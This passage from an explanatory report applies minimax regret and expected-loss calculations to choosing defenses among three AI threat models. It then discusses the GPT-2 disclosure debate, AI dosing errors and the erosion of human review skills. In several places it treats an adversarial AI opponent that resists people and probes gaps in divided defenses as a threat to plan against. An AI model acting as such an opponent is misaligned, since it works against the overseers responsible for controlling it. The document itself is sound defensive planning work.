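| Containment | 20 (0) | 70 (45) | 60 (30) | 45 |
| Access limits | 80 (60) | 25 (0) | 90 (60) | 60 |
| Safeguards against an AI opponent | 50 (30) | 60 (35) | 30 (0) | 35 |
| Split among all three | 45 (25) | 45 (20) | 50 (20) | 25 |

If the company buys containment and the threat turns out to be misuse, it loses 70. Access limits would have kept the loss to 25, so the regret is 45. Splitting the money is not the best choice for any single threat, but its maximum regret, 25, is the smallest of the options.

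This rule, called minimax regret, doesn't require probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested it in 1951 because he thought judging each option only by its worst outcome was too pessimistic. Climate researchers also have many rival models and no agreement on which is right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses published work to build 100 versions of the economics and physics, then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them.

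A planner who can estimate probabilities should use them. Let m be the probability of misuse, with the rest shared equally between spread and an AI opponent. The expected losses are then:

- containment: 40 + 30m
- access limits: 85 − 60m
- safeguards against an AI opponent: 40 + 20m
- split: 47.5 − 2.5m

Access limits have the lowest expected loss when m is above about 65%, splitting the money is best between 33% and 65%, and putting everything into safeguards against an AI opponent is best below 33%. The planner therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of m. Two colleagues who put it at 40% and 60% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should split the money.

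If the threats are equally likely, the best options lose 46.7 on average. If the company could learn which threat it faced before spending anything, it would lose only 25. Good answers to the three questions would therefore reduce the expected loss by up to about 22, or almost half.

The result depends most on how well a divided defense works. Three half-funded defenses may have more gaps for an AI opponent to find. If the split's loss against an AI opponent were above 65 instead of 50, safeguards would have the smallest maximum regret, 35. At a loss of 70, for example, the split's regret there would be 40.

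Minimax regret also has a well-known flaw: adding an option nobody wants can change the recommendation. Suppose an extreme set of safeguards would cut the loss from an AI opponent to 5 but lead to losses of 100 under the other two threats. No sensible planner would choose it, but including it raises the split's maximum regret to 45. The maximum regret of ordinary safeguards stays at 35, so they become the recommended option. A planner should remove such proposals before comparing regrets, and be suspicious of a result that depends on one of them.

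### One model or several

The best argument for a single dominant model is speed. If an outbreak doubles every three hours, the number of cases quadruples during a six-hour debate about which model to use. A single model also gives everyone the same vocabulary and the same number to watch, and makes it clear who is in charge. A small company may have only one person to do all of this work.

A plan's simplicity is a reason to prefer it, but it isn't evidence that the plan fits the threat. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also question the need to choose one hypothesis, since a researcher can report what follows from each one that the evidence allows.

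Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which AI researchers relied on one neighboring field, computer security. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Two students who had rebuilt the model also drew on computer security when they criticized OpenAI. They argued that its delay of several months was too long, because people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

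Neither side had established that releasing an AI model was comparable to disclosing a software flaw. A month may be enough to patch a program, but no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Criminals had already exploited that trust by faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publishing AI research probably helps defenders less than publishing software flaws does. GPT-2 looks harmless today, so the episode is weak evidence about how long OpenAI should have waited, but it does show that opposing sides can rely on the same comparison without testing it.

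The two arguments apply to different moments. During an incident, one person should lead with one model, usually the one whose mistakes are easiest to undo. Disconnecting a machine for a day, for example, is easier to reverse than publishing a detection method. That person should write down at the start what would make them switch, such as new cases after the suspected attacker has lost access. When the company sets its yearly budget, a few extra days of thought do little harm, so planners should work through all three models.

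### Harms outside all three models

Some of the most common harms fit none of the three models. An AI system that misreads a medical record and recommends the wrong dose is not spreading, serving a criminal or resisting anyone. For such mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable systems, gradual release, automatic checks on whether an action is safe, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, but they are considering harm to humanity as a whole, and for a hospital, wrong doses may do more harm than hackers.

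Slow social changes are harder to plan for. Suppose every company in an industry lets AI do the work that junior staff used to learn from. Fifteen years later, few people in the industry can tell when the AI is wrong, even though each company's decision was reasonable and no single company could have prevented the result. Shah and colleagues leave such structural risks out of their technical plan because each one tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that no developer can create alone.

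Security logs won't record such a change, so somebody has to measure it directly. Once a year, a company could plant a few errors in AI-written work and count how many its reviewers find without help. If the share they found fell from 80% to 50% over five years, the company would know that its human checks were failing, even if it had never had an incident.
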